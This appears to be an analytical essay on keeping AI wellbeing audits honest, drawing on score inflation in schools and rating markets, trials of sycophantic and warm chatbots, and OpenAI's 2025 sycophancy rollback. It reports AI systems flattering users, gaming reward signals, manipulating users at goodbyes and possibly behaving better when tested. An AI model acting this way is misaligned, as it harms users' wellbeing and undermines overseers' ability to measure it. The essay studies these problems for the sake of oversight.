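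Suppose a state always tests area with a drawing of a rectangle that has two labelled sides. Teachers can drill pupils to multiply the two numbers. An audit question might instead give the perimeter and one side. If scores on the drawings rise over several years and scores on the audit questions don't, pupils have learned to answer the usual question without understanding area any better. Pupils answer both kinds of question in the same sitting, so a difference in motivation can't easily explain the result.

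*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* describes the first three trials, on mathematics tests in three grades where earlier work had found inflation. The audit questions often worked as expected, although the design made inflation hard to detect.

A company that trained its assistant on predicted answers to "I have felt calm and relaxed" could also survey users about concrete events, such as how many evenings they had spent with friends. If reported calm rose without any change in such events, the company would have a reason to look further. This wouldn't prove that the reports were inflated, since people can become calmer without going out more. The company would have to keep the extra questions out of training and replace them regularly.

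The reply by Briggs (2010), *Validate High Stakes Inferences by Designing Good Experiments, Not Audit Items*, favours experiments over audit questions, as its title suggests. States can't easily assign pupils at random to years with and without a rewarded test, but AI companies already assign users at random to different versions, so they could run experiments and use audits too.

### Private ratings that became public

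The school studies show that results on a measure with rewards attached can diverge from results on one without. They provide little evidence about how long a measure stays accurate once rewards are attached to it. The closest measurement of that probably comes from an online marketplace for freelance work, which collected ratings in private and later published them.

In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) studied the ratings that employers on a freelancing site gave freelancers after each job. The average public rating rose from 3.74 stars out of five at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. The rise could reflect better work or more generous ratings for the same work.

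In April 2013 the site began asking employers privately whether they would hire the same person again, and promised not to show the answers to the freelancer or other employers. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not". Over the same period, fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Of the employers who privately answered "definitely not", 28% still gave the freelancer at least four stars, while almost no employers gave a favorable private answer and a low public rating.

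In June 2014, the site replaced the private question with a scale from 0 to 10. Over the following months, the average private score fell while the average public rating of the same jobs rose slightly. Employers were apparently rating more generously in public even as they became less satisfied.

The researchers used employers' written comments to estimate how much of the long rise came from lower standards. They trained a model to predict star ratings from comments made in early 2006 and applied it to later ones. By early 2016 the average rating had risen from 3.96 to 4.86 stars, but the model predicted only 4.25 from the comments. By this method, the 0.61-star difference, or 68% of the increase, was inflation. Training the model on a later and larger set of comments lowered the estimate to 57%.

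The researchers also compared the ratings given with sentences that appeared word for word in comments from both 2008 and 2015, and estimated the share at 52%. For example, in the 2020 revision of *Reputation Inflation*, work that employers called "terrible" earned an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. The 2017 version, *Reputation in the Long-Run*, estimated the share at 35–45%, so the exact figure depends on the method. These estimates may all be too low, because the comments probably became more flattering as well.

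In March 2015 the site began showing freelancers' average private scores on their profiles. It updated each average only after five new scores, so freelancers couldn't tell who had given which score. The private scores then rose, while the tone of the written comments hardly changed. In the researchers' preferred estimate, the scores rose immediately by 0.07 points, relative to what the comments predicted, and by a further 0.011 points each month.

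After 15 months, that adds up to about 0.23 points. The average had been about 9.1, so inflation had closed roughly a quarter of the gap to the top of the scale. At the same rate, the average would reach 10 in about seven years, and the scores would then contain almost no information. This projection uses little more than a year of data. The public ratings rose quickly at first and then levelled off, and the private ones might do the same.

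The private score began to drift as soon as it affected people's careers, but it would probably have remained partly informative for years, so there was no clear point at which it stopped being useful. During the months when only the site's staff could see the numerical scores, they showed no sign of inflation. This is mild evidence that looking at a measure distorts it less than attaching consequences to it, though the private period was short and the site changed the rule for everyone at once, so there was no control group.

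### Why employers rounded up

The private scores rose even though the site had made them hard to trace, so employers probably weren't raising them out of fear that an angry freelancer would complain or refuse to work for them again. Filippas and colleagues conclude that many employers didn't want to damage someone's prospects.

In their model, an employer who has received bad work gives an honest rating only if

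b > c × Δw

Here b is the satisfaction of telling the truth, Δw is the pay the freelancer loses because of a bad rating, and c is how much of that loss the employer feels. Private ratings were more honest because they cost the freelancer little or nothing, whereas publishing them raised Δw.

Rating inflation may not correct itself. In the model, a bad rating hurts a freelancer less once people know that most ratings are inflated, but it still hurts, so employers still have a reason to be kind. Suppose half of freelancers do good work 90% of the time and the rest do so 50% of the time, and a good job is worth $100. If every employer rates honestly, a bad rating leaves a freelancer's expected pay for the next job about $19 lower than a good one would. If almost every employer gives good ratings regardless of the work, the difference is still about $13, because the few bad ratings that appear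 are all genuine.

Users of an AI assistant could face a similar choice. If they knew low wellbeing scores might lead the company to change or withdraw an assistant they were fond of, some would report feeling better than they did. Anonymous answers wouldn't prevent this, since the users would be protecting the assistant rather than themselves. A survey that asks about sleep and mood, without mentioning the assistant, gives them less reason to think about what might happen to it.

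The study also shows why it helps to keep a spare measure. After the site published the private scores, the researchers could detect the inflation only because they had the written comments, which few people read and the site didn't score.

### Recovery targets in England's talking-therapy service

England's health service has set a target based on questionnaires much more like the WHO-5. Its talking therapy programme for depression and anxiety, which began in 2008 and is now called NHS Talking Therapies, asks patients to fill in a depression form and an anxiety form at every session. A patient counts as recovered if at least one score was above the clinical cutoff at the start of treatment and both are below it at the end. The national target was for half of patients to recover. The reported rate rose from about 45% in 2013–14 to about 51% in 2017–18.

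The rise is well documented, but its cause is less clear. Services may have improved, for instance by offering more sessions or shorter waits. They may also have become better at producing a favourable final score. Critics, including some therapists, have alleged that services avoided patients who were unlikely to recover or timed the end of treatment to improve their figures. These accounts show that the target gave services an incentive to do so, but not how often they did.

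The definition of recovery also creates a problem even when everyone is honest. The cutoff on the depression form is 10 out of 27. A patient whose score falls from 10 to 9 can count as recovered, while one who improves much more, from 25 to 12, can't. A service trying to meet the target therefore has a reason to concentrate on patients near the cutoff. The health service has since added targets for "reliable" recovery and improvement, which count only changes too large to be measurement error. These targets exclude trivial changes but still rely on the same forms.

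Michael Scott, a psychologist, attempted an outside check by assessing 90 of the programme's patients in diagnostic interviews. He reported in 2018 that only about one in ten had fully recovered, far below the official rate. But Scott was assessing them as an expert witness in injury claims, so they were not typical of the programme's patients and may have had a reason to report continuing symptoms. Blind interviews with a random sample of patients would be much better evidence, and without something like them nobody can say how much of the increase in reported recovery was inflation.

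### Happiness as a government target

Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer, two economists who study happiness, have made the same argument about whole countries. They think happiness surveys are useful for research, but they oppose having governments try to maximize the national average. People have had little reason to answer dishonestly so far, because little depended on the results. If policy depended on them, people could exaggerate their unhappiness to get help or to punish a government they disliked. Governments could change the questions, choose a convenient time to ask them, or leave out groups such as prisoners. Frey and Stutzer would rather give the findings to voters, as one source of information in political debate.

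Frey and Jana Gallus later repeated the argument, concluding that a national happiness index would stop being trustworthy once it became an official goal, even if it had been accurate before. That conclusion seems too strong. One person's answer hardly affects the average of a large survey, so few people would gain by lying. Manipulation by governments is the more serious risk, and an independent statistics office can reduce it.

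The prediction has not yet had a good test. Britain's statistics office has asked people about their life satisfaction, happiness and anxiety since 2011, and New Zealand presented a "wellbeing budget" in 2019, but neither country made ministers' pay or departments' funding depend mainly on the average answer. The lack of any known scandal over these figures is consistent with the idea that measures last longer when little depends on them. It doesn't show what would happen if a government were determined to raise a happiness score.

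### When software does the optimizing

In all of these cases, people did the gaming. To game a test, a teacher has to work out what it rewards, want a higher score, and decide how to get it, and many teachers will refuse to cheat. Reinforcement learning can produce gaming without any of these steps. In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, for example, the assistant said goodbye to people who weren't leaving, though nobody intended it to.

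Some of the remedies used in schools and marketplaces, such as tighter security, penalties for cheating and anonymous ratings, work by changing what people dare or want to do. They have no effect on training, because a training algorithm doesn't fear consequences or feel guilt.

The time these measures took to fail is also a poor guide to how long one would last in AI training. Kentucky's gap took up to two years to open, and the marketplace's private scores were still drifting after more than a year. People needed that time to learn what the measure rewarded and to copy one another. A company can test far more replies in weeks of training than a school can test teaching methods in a decade. If it put predicted wellbeing into its reward, it shouldn't expect the prediction to stay accurate for seven years.

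In one respect, though, software is easier to keep away from an audit than people are. Teachers can learn what NAEP covers and prepare for it even though they never see their pupils' results. A training algorithm responds only to the scores it receives, so it can't directly optimize for a survey that the company has left out of training. It can still raise the survey score as a side effect of optimizing for something related, such as user approval.

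The evidence from schools does apply fairly directly to the staff, who choose the training data, decide which versions to keep, and may have bonuses or reputations that depend on the outcome. The government publishes no NAEP scores for individual schools, and a company could similarly limit the pressure on its staff by reporting its wellbeing audit for the assistant as a whole and not for each product team. Teams would lose some useful information, but no manager could use the audit to rank them.

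## Studies of AI users: what wellbeing audits detect and what they miss

A wellbeing audit adds information to a count of thumbs-up clicks only if users sometimes approve of an assistant that does them no good. Several large randomized trials have tested this since 2025, and in three of them people gave better ratings to a version that brought no lasting benefit or did slight harm. The effects were small on average, though, and the WHO-5 wellbeing questionnaire would probably have missed some of them.

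### The flattery people prefer

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each talked with an AI model about a real conflict from their own lives. One version of the model took the user's side about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other disapproved of what the user had done.

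Immediately afterwards, people rated the sycophantic version about 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. On a seven-point scale, they were also about one point more certain that they had been in the right, and half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Across the experiments, 75% of participants who had received a critical reply apologized or admitted fault when writing to the other person in the dispute, compared with 50% of those who had received a flattering one.

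A company choosing between these versions by user ratings would pick the flattering one. But the experiments measured intentions after a single exchange. They had no neutral version, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people more contrite. They also didn't measure wellbeing. A person who leaves a quarrel convinced they were right may feel cheerful and sleep well, and so score high on the WHO-5, while the other person is left worse off.

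In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Every other day, participants discussed a personal topic with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, while a control group used none. Compared with the neutral group, people who used the sycophantic AI felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. But they were less satisfied with their real-life social contact, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

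The drop in satisfaction is hard to interpret, because people in the sycophantic group spent as much time with others as people in the neutral group did. The researchers' analysis suggests that satisfaction fell because the AI came to seem nearly as understanding as friends and family. A questionnaire can't distinguish whether those relationships had started to give people less or people had begun to judge them by a higher standard. This is some of the best evidence so far that an assistant can change how people answer questions about the rest of their lives, in this case by lowering their ratings.

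### A month with a friendlier assistant

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a model's replies invited friendship. They made five versions, from cold and formal to very warm, by adding an adjustable signal to the model's internal activations. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each, and participants had a short conversation with it every weekday for four weeks.

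People rated the warmer versions about 7 points more engaging and 5 points more likeable on 100-point scales, though no more helpful. Their mood after a conversation was also 2.5 points better. The warmer versions saw their lead in engagement shrink from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth, so first-day ratings overstated how much people would enjoy them later. Users of the warmer versions were also 6 points sadder when conversations ended, a sign of attachment, and that gap widened over the month. They were about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future.

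Wellbeing hardly differed between the warm and cold groups. Before and after the month, participants completed the WHO-5 and questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact, which the researchers combined into two scores. The groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health, with a margin of error of 0.05 either way, and by 0.04 on social health, which could easily be chance. If the WHO-5 alone behaved like the combined score, its margin would be about one point out of 100. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large average effect, but it couldn't detect the half-point differences between versions assumed earlier.

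An audit that relied on the WHO-5 would probably have found nothing wrong with the warm versions. Whether that would be a mistake depends on whether attachment is itself a harm. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, and estimated that the warm versions added one such person for every 23 users. This pattern may be cause for concern, but it doesn't prove harm, because people form habits around many harmless things. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial with 183 people in which word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion.

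*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI, found less of a conflict between engagement and wellbeing. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal topics. People with the engaging voice talked longest, at 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. For a given amount of use, they ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who used text.

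Comparing versions for a given amount of use leaves out any harm that a version does by getting people to talk longer. Heavier users ended up lonelier and more dependent, and they socialized less. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, and people whose month was going badly may have talked more, so the trial can't show whether heavy use caused the loneliness.

### Advice that people follow

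In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 95% answered a second survey two to three weeks later. In that survey, 76% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 60% of the hobby group.

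The researchers combined ten questionnaires, including the WHO-5, into one wellbeing score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. At the second survey the gap was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Measuring wellbeing only right after the conversation would therefore have suggested a harm that didn't last, so early answers can mislead in either direction.

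People who followed the advice improved by 0.11 more than people who didn't, but the corresponding difference in the hobby group was 0.17. The extra improvement therefore probably had more to do with the kind of person who acts on suggestions than with the advice. A company that surveyed only users who had asked for advice would have no hobby group for comparison and could wrongly conclude that the advice was effective.

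The control group also talked to the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none. The researchers filtered out potentially harmful replies. Like the two trials that each lasted a month, this one used a model from 2024, and current assistants may be better at both advice and flattery.

### Taking the assistant away

If two versions of an assistant affect users in the same way, a comparison between them will show no difference. A company that only compares each new version with the last could therefore miss a harm that all its versions cause.

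Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and blocked their access to more than thirty AI assistants. The block lasted fourteen days for one group and one day for the other. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group, whose members also saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Two weeks after the block ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 people answered that survey.

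These were regular users who had chosen to rely on ChatGPT, and a company looking at their usage would have thought it was serving them well. The block had no detectable effect on their emotional state or broader wellbeing, so an audit would have found nothing without a loneliness questionnaire. This result is less certain than the others. The loneliness estimate was barely statistically significant, participants knew how long they were going without AI, and everyone had agreed to give it up for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent users.

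### Surveys, classifiers and scripted tests

All of these trials used surveys, and most paid people to answer. A company auditing its own product can also use classifiers, which are programs that label real conversations, and scripted tests, in which developers give the model prepared or simulated conversations and grade its replies.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combined a survey with classifiers. In November 2024 OpenAI showed some ChatGPT users a pop-up with eleven questions, and 4,076 responded. Of these, 1,743 were among the heaviest users of its voice mode. Their answers differed only slightly from those of other users, though they were a little more likely to call ChatGPT a friend. But people chose whether to respond, and the pop-up appeared only on the website, while voice mode was at first available only on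 phones. The questions were mainly about how people saw ChatGPT, so the survey measured their relationship with the product more than their wellbeing.

The researchers also ran 25 classifiers on more than 3 million conversations. Each used a language model to check for one thing, such as whether the user seemed lonely or whether the assistant had used a pet name. No person read the conversations. By the classifiers' measures, a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content. The classifier results also correlated with the survey answers.

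Classifiers can cover every conversation within hours, whereas a delayed survey takes weeks and covers only the people who reply. But a classifier can only assess what users type, and the assistant influences what they type. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people were more comfortable sharing personal information with the warmer versions. A warmer assistant could therefore increase the number of users flagged as lonely without making anyone lonelier, and a colder one could reduce that number by making people less willing to mention loneliness.

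Scripted tests work before release and can include situations too rare or dangerous to wait for. They can also reveal behaviour that a wellbeing questionnaire doesn't cover. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit in which five of six companion apps used manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt, when users said goodbye.

Scripted tests measure only the assistant's replies, so they miss what happens to users afterwards. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that single-session tests miss harms that build up through many small nudges. OpenAI has moved some way towards longer tests. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) mentions simulations of extended conversations, and *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes tests for risks that become clear only across several separate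 conversations. A capable model might also recognize a test and behave better in it than with a real user.

An assistant's apparent improvement can depend heavily on how it is measured. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives three results for how one update handled users with possible signs of psychosis, mania or delusion. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell by nearly 90%. OpenAI estimated that failures fell by 65% in real conversations. Clinicians who read replies to difficult conversations found 39% fewer undesirable ones, but they compared the update with an older model, GPT-4o.

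The test score probably exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models were getting wrong, so a new model would tend to do better on them even if it failed as often as the old ones on other cases. OpenAI also uses the same written definitions of good and bad replies to train the model and track its performance. That is a sensible way to fix known faults, but it makes these scores much closer to training measures than to a held-out audit.

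### How many people an audit needs

The usual formula for comparing the average scores of two equal groups is:

respondents per version = 15.7 ÷ d²

An audit needs about 6,300 respondents per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05 standard deviations, or about one point on the WHO-5, at the 5% significance level.

Rare harms are much harder to detect. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that, in a given week, 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. These groups partly overlap. In February 2026 the company reported more than 900 million weekly users. Of 900 million people, 0.07% is about 630,000 and 0.15% is about 1.35 million. The figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed,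 since many of these users would have had the same problems without it.

If an update lowered the wellbeing of 0.15% of users by one standard deviation, or 20 points on the WHO-5, and affected nobody else, the average would fall by 0.0015 standard deviations. Detecting that drop would take about 7 million respondents per version. If 5% of people answer the survey, the company would have to invite 140 million users of each version. Detecting the same harm to 0.07% of users would take about 32 million respondents per version. A survey of 6,300 people would include only about nine users with heightened attachment and four with signs of psychosis or mania, even if they were as likely to reply as anyone else.

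Counting people who get much worse is more efficient than averaging everyone's scores, but some people get worse whatever the assistant does. In the advice trial, Luettgau and colleagues found that about 6–8% of participants deteriorated on short depression and anxiety questionnaires within three weeks, regardless of the kind of conversation they had. The table assumes a background rate of 7% for the survey count.

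| Change caused by the update | What the company compares | People needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone falls by 0.05 standard deviations | Average score | 6,300 |
| 0.15% of users fall by one standard deviation | Average score | 7 million |
| Share who deteriorate rises from 7% to 7.15% | Count from a survey | 460,000 |
| Share with a rare warning sign rises from 0.15% to 0.165% | Count from a classifier | 1.1 million |
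| Share with a rare warning sign doubles to 0.30% | Count from a classifier | 16,000 |

A company can run a classifier on a million users' conversations far more easily than it can persuade half a million people to fill in a form. To detect rare and severe harms, it therefore has to rely mainly on classifiers, the instrument that the assistant can influence most directly.

False alarms make this worse. OpenAI acknowledges that catching a useful share of rare cases means accepting some false alarms. Suppose that 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a classifier catches 630 of them but also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the other users. It will flag about 1,130 people per million, 44% of them wrongly. If a new version's style of conversation raised the error rate to one in 1,000, the number flagged would also rise by 44%, even if the number of people who were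 ill stayed the same.

Clinicians could check for this by reading a random sample of flagged conversations from each version without knowing which version produced them. Their judgments would be somewhat uncertain. When OpenAI's experts judged whether replies in sensitive conversations were acceptable, they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

### How a held-out measure can still mislead

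Keeping a measure out of training preserves its accuracy, but it may not have been very accurate to begin with. The WHO-5's five statements don't mention loneliness, dependence on a chatbot or how the user treats other people, and the trials found effects on all three. A company that used only the WHO-5 could miss all of these effects, even if it never trained on the scores. Adding a loneliness scale and a few questions about relationships would help, although each extra comparison increases the risk of a false alarm.

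Answers can also shift for reasons unrelated to the assistant. In the 28-day trial by Fang and colleagues, loneliness fell slightly across the groups, and so did socializing with other people. Every group used ChatGPT, so the researchers couldn't rule out holidays or the time of year as the cause. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) included a control group in its trial of an AI mental-health programme at universities. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, and the extra fall among people who used the programme was tiny. Anyone comparing only those people's answers before and after would have attributed the whole fall to the programme.

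A randomized comparison avoids that mistake, but it doesn't remove differences in who replies. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI. About a year later, 439 of them replied to a follow-up survey, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. An audit that invited only current users would have missed those 108, who might have left because the product was bad for them or because their lives had improved.

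A modest difference in who replies can change the average score by more than the effect an audit is meant to detect. Suppose a tenth of users score 30 on the WHO-5 and the rest score 65, giving an average of 61.5. If a new version made the low-scoring tenth half as likely to answer the survey, the average among respondents would rise to 63.2 without any change in how anyone felt. This 1.7-point rise is larger than the one-point difference a survey of 6,300 people per version could detect, and surveying more people wouldn't correct it. The company would do better to choose its sample before releasing the update, keep contacting the people in it who stop using the assistant, and spend part of its budget on persuading a random group of non-responders to answer.

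## Company records: the pressure to favour usage over wellbeing warnings

Even an accurate wellbeing audit only makes a difference if the people who control releases act on it. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers were uneasy about an update to ChatGPT, but the company released it because the users who had tried it liked it, then began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI published an account of its mistake, and *The New York Times* later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, so outsiders know more about this decision than about almost any other like it.

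### The update that users liked

The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI says its developers test many small changes to training separately and then combine them. The changes in this update included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a new reward signal. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

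*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a *Times* investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes how OpenAI chose which version of ChatGPT to release. Engineers made many candidates and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. In A/B tests of those candidates, users preferred the answers from a version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

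That result was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had just started training the model to earn thumbs-up clicks, and its A/B tests also counted them, so a good score partly confirmed that the training had worked. How often people came back was a separate measure, but flattery can raise that too.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and thought it felt off. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the *Times* that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release, and most of them looked good. Overruling them because of an impression would have felt risky. OpenAI released HH based on the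 numbers, and later said this was the wrong decision.

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April, and users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring GG, the version from late March. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which included GG. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. A test comparing HH only with GG would have missed any flattery the two had in common.

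### A held-out measure with no power

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI did have researchers studying emotional reliance and the model's tendency to mirror its users, and in autumn 2024 some of its safety researchers had worked with MIT on the studies of ChatGPT users described earlier. None of this work had become part of the release process. Emotional reliance was therefore a held-out measure in the sense that OpenAI wasn't training on it, but a poor result also couldn't delay a launch.

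A wellbeing survey might not have stopped HH either. A survey sent after four weeks of use would have come too late unless OpenAI had delayed the release by at least a month. It might also have found nothing, since in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with much warmer assistants made no visible difference to emotional health. The expert testers noticed something wrong before the release, and ordinary users noticed within days of it. So the episode is better evidence for giving authority to quick human judgments and tests of specific behaviour than for relying on the WHO-5.

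### What OpenAI changed

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI promised to treat problems of personality, deception and reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good and the evidence was only qualitative. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. Outsiders can't easily check whether it has kept the first promise, because they would probably never learn of a launch blocked for these reasons.

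In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for. It said it had changed how it used feedback, was working on measures of long-term usefulness, and had started reminding people to take breaks during long sessions. It also said it still tracked whether users returned daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. People do abandon tools that don't work, so return rates are some evidence of usefulness, but daily return was also one of the measures on which HH had done well.

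GPT-5, the default model that OpenAI released that month, was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies in mental-health emergencies than GPT-4o. Psychiatrists at Stanford who compared the two models also found GPT-5 better at detecting mental-health problems, though not at noticing harmful patterns over a long conversation. Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold and that they had lost a friend. OpenAI had released a safer model that some of its customers liked less, which is evidence against the view that companies always put usage ahead of wellbeing.

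Signals from users still played a part in training. GPT-5 has a router that decides whether a quick model or a slower one answers each message. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* says the company trains this router continuously on signals including which responses people prefer. Using preferences to train the router gives them a narrower role than using them to reward the replies themselves.

In October OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future releases. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives the 15 August model a score of 0.507 on the new test and the 3 October model 0.976, so failures fell from about half of the test cases to about one in forty. OpenAI created the test for the October launch, and its error rates don't represent ordinary use. Within six months, emotional reliance had gone from a research subject with no influence on releases to a score that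 the company was raising. The change probably did users some good. But OpenAI also trains its models on the kind of definitions that such tests use, so the measure became much less independent as it gained influence over releases.

### Code orange and code red

Also in October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report only that goal, and others may have concerned users' welfare. OpenAI's spokesperson told them the company aimed for "healthy engagement".

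Altman followed with a "code red" on 1 December. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI would delay other projects, including its advertising plans, to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), in *The Wall Street Journal*, adds that Altman's memo asked for "better use of user signals". The reporters took this as a call to rely more heavily on sources such as one-click feedback, though the phrase could also mean more careful use. They write that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of this approach and could now benefit from it.

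Other passages from their report, quoted on ziyunli's personal blog, describe those signals. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on which ones they preferred. Early versions trained heavily on these preferences were not noticeably better at science or reasoning, but daily use rose by what one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

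OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite protests from a small group of devoted users. Fortune (2026) reports that the company took into account how much people liked GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now set how warm and enthusiastic the assistant was. Letting each user decide is better than training everyone's assistant to be warmer, but it doesn't show that the people who choose more warmth are better off.

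OpenAI has also continued to work on harms that satisfaction scores miss. In one project, it found that its reasoning models could identify an assistant's misbehaviour from how a conversation unfolded, even when the user hadn't noticed anything wrong. When it gave ChatGPT summaries of earlier signs of risk, users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with the summaries and those written without them, so at least some safeguards can be added with little or no loss of user approval.

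More of the record may eventually come out in court. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy, user retention and other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Eight states sued the company in October. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* describes Arizona's claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to simulate compassion and prolong engagement, including among minors. The courts have yet to rule on these allegations. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it had built protections for different ages that many competitors lack, and pointed to its parental controls and break reminders.

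### Facebook's surveys and its points formula

Leaked documents from Facebook cover a similar conflict over several years. Mark Zuckerberg said that the 2018 change to the news feed, which favoured "meaningful social interactions", was meant to improve wellbeing. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes the company's formula for scoring those interactions. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five, and a significant comment thirty, with multipliers that depended on how the people were connected. Before multipliers, a post that started an argument with four significant comments earned 120 points, more than a post with a hundred likes.

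According to internal memos, the company also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and it feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

The change had some good effects. Users found posts from people close to them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, and the posts were more trustworthy. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Partnership on AI notes that a related change to video had already cut that time by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day, so the company did accept a loss of usage. The number of people using Facebook each day mostly rose in tests.

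But in the summer of 2018 the company's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly, and many said their feeds had got worse. Facebook's researchers concluded that the formula's emphasis on comments and reshares was spreading angry and false posts. Publishers and politicians had also adapted to the formula. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%.

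The surveys had detected a problem within about six months. In spring 2020 Facebook reduced one of the features responsible, a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares, but mainly for civic and health topics. Some of the delay came from having to find the cause, since a survey can show that people dislike their feeds without showing why. But when Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the fix, Zuckerberg resisted. Stepanov's memo records the answer as "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI was the score for meaningful social interactions, which the company had introduced to improve wellbeing.

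Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, told reporters that people will exploit any optimization in some way and that the company had a team to find and limit the damage. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political posts.

### When survey-based ranking reduced visits

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes a more direct test of what the company would give up. Facebook asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that they were more likely to call widely seen posts bad. A team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad and moved those posts down the feed. In early tests this reduced the amount of objectionable content people saw, but they also opened Facebook less often. Executives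 closely watch the number of these visits, which the company calls "sessions".

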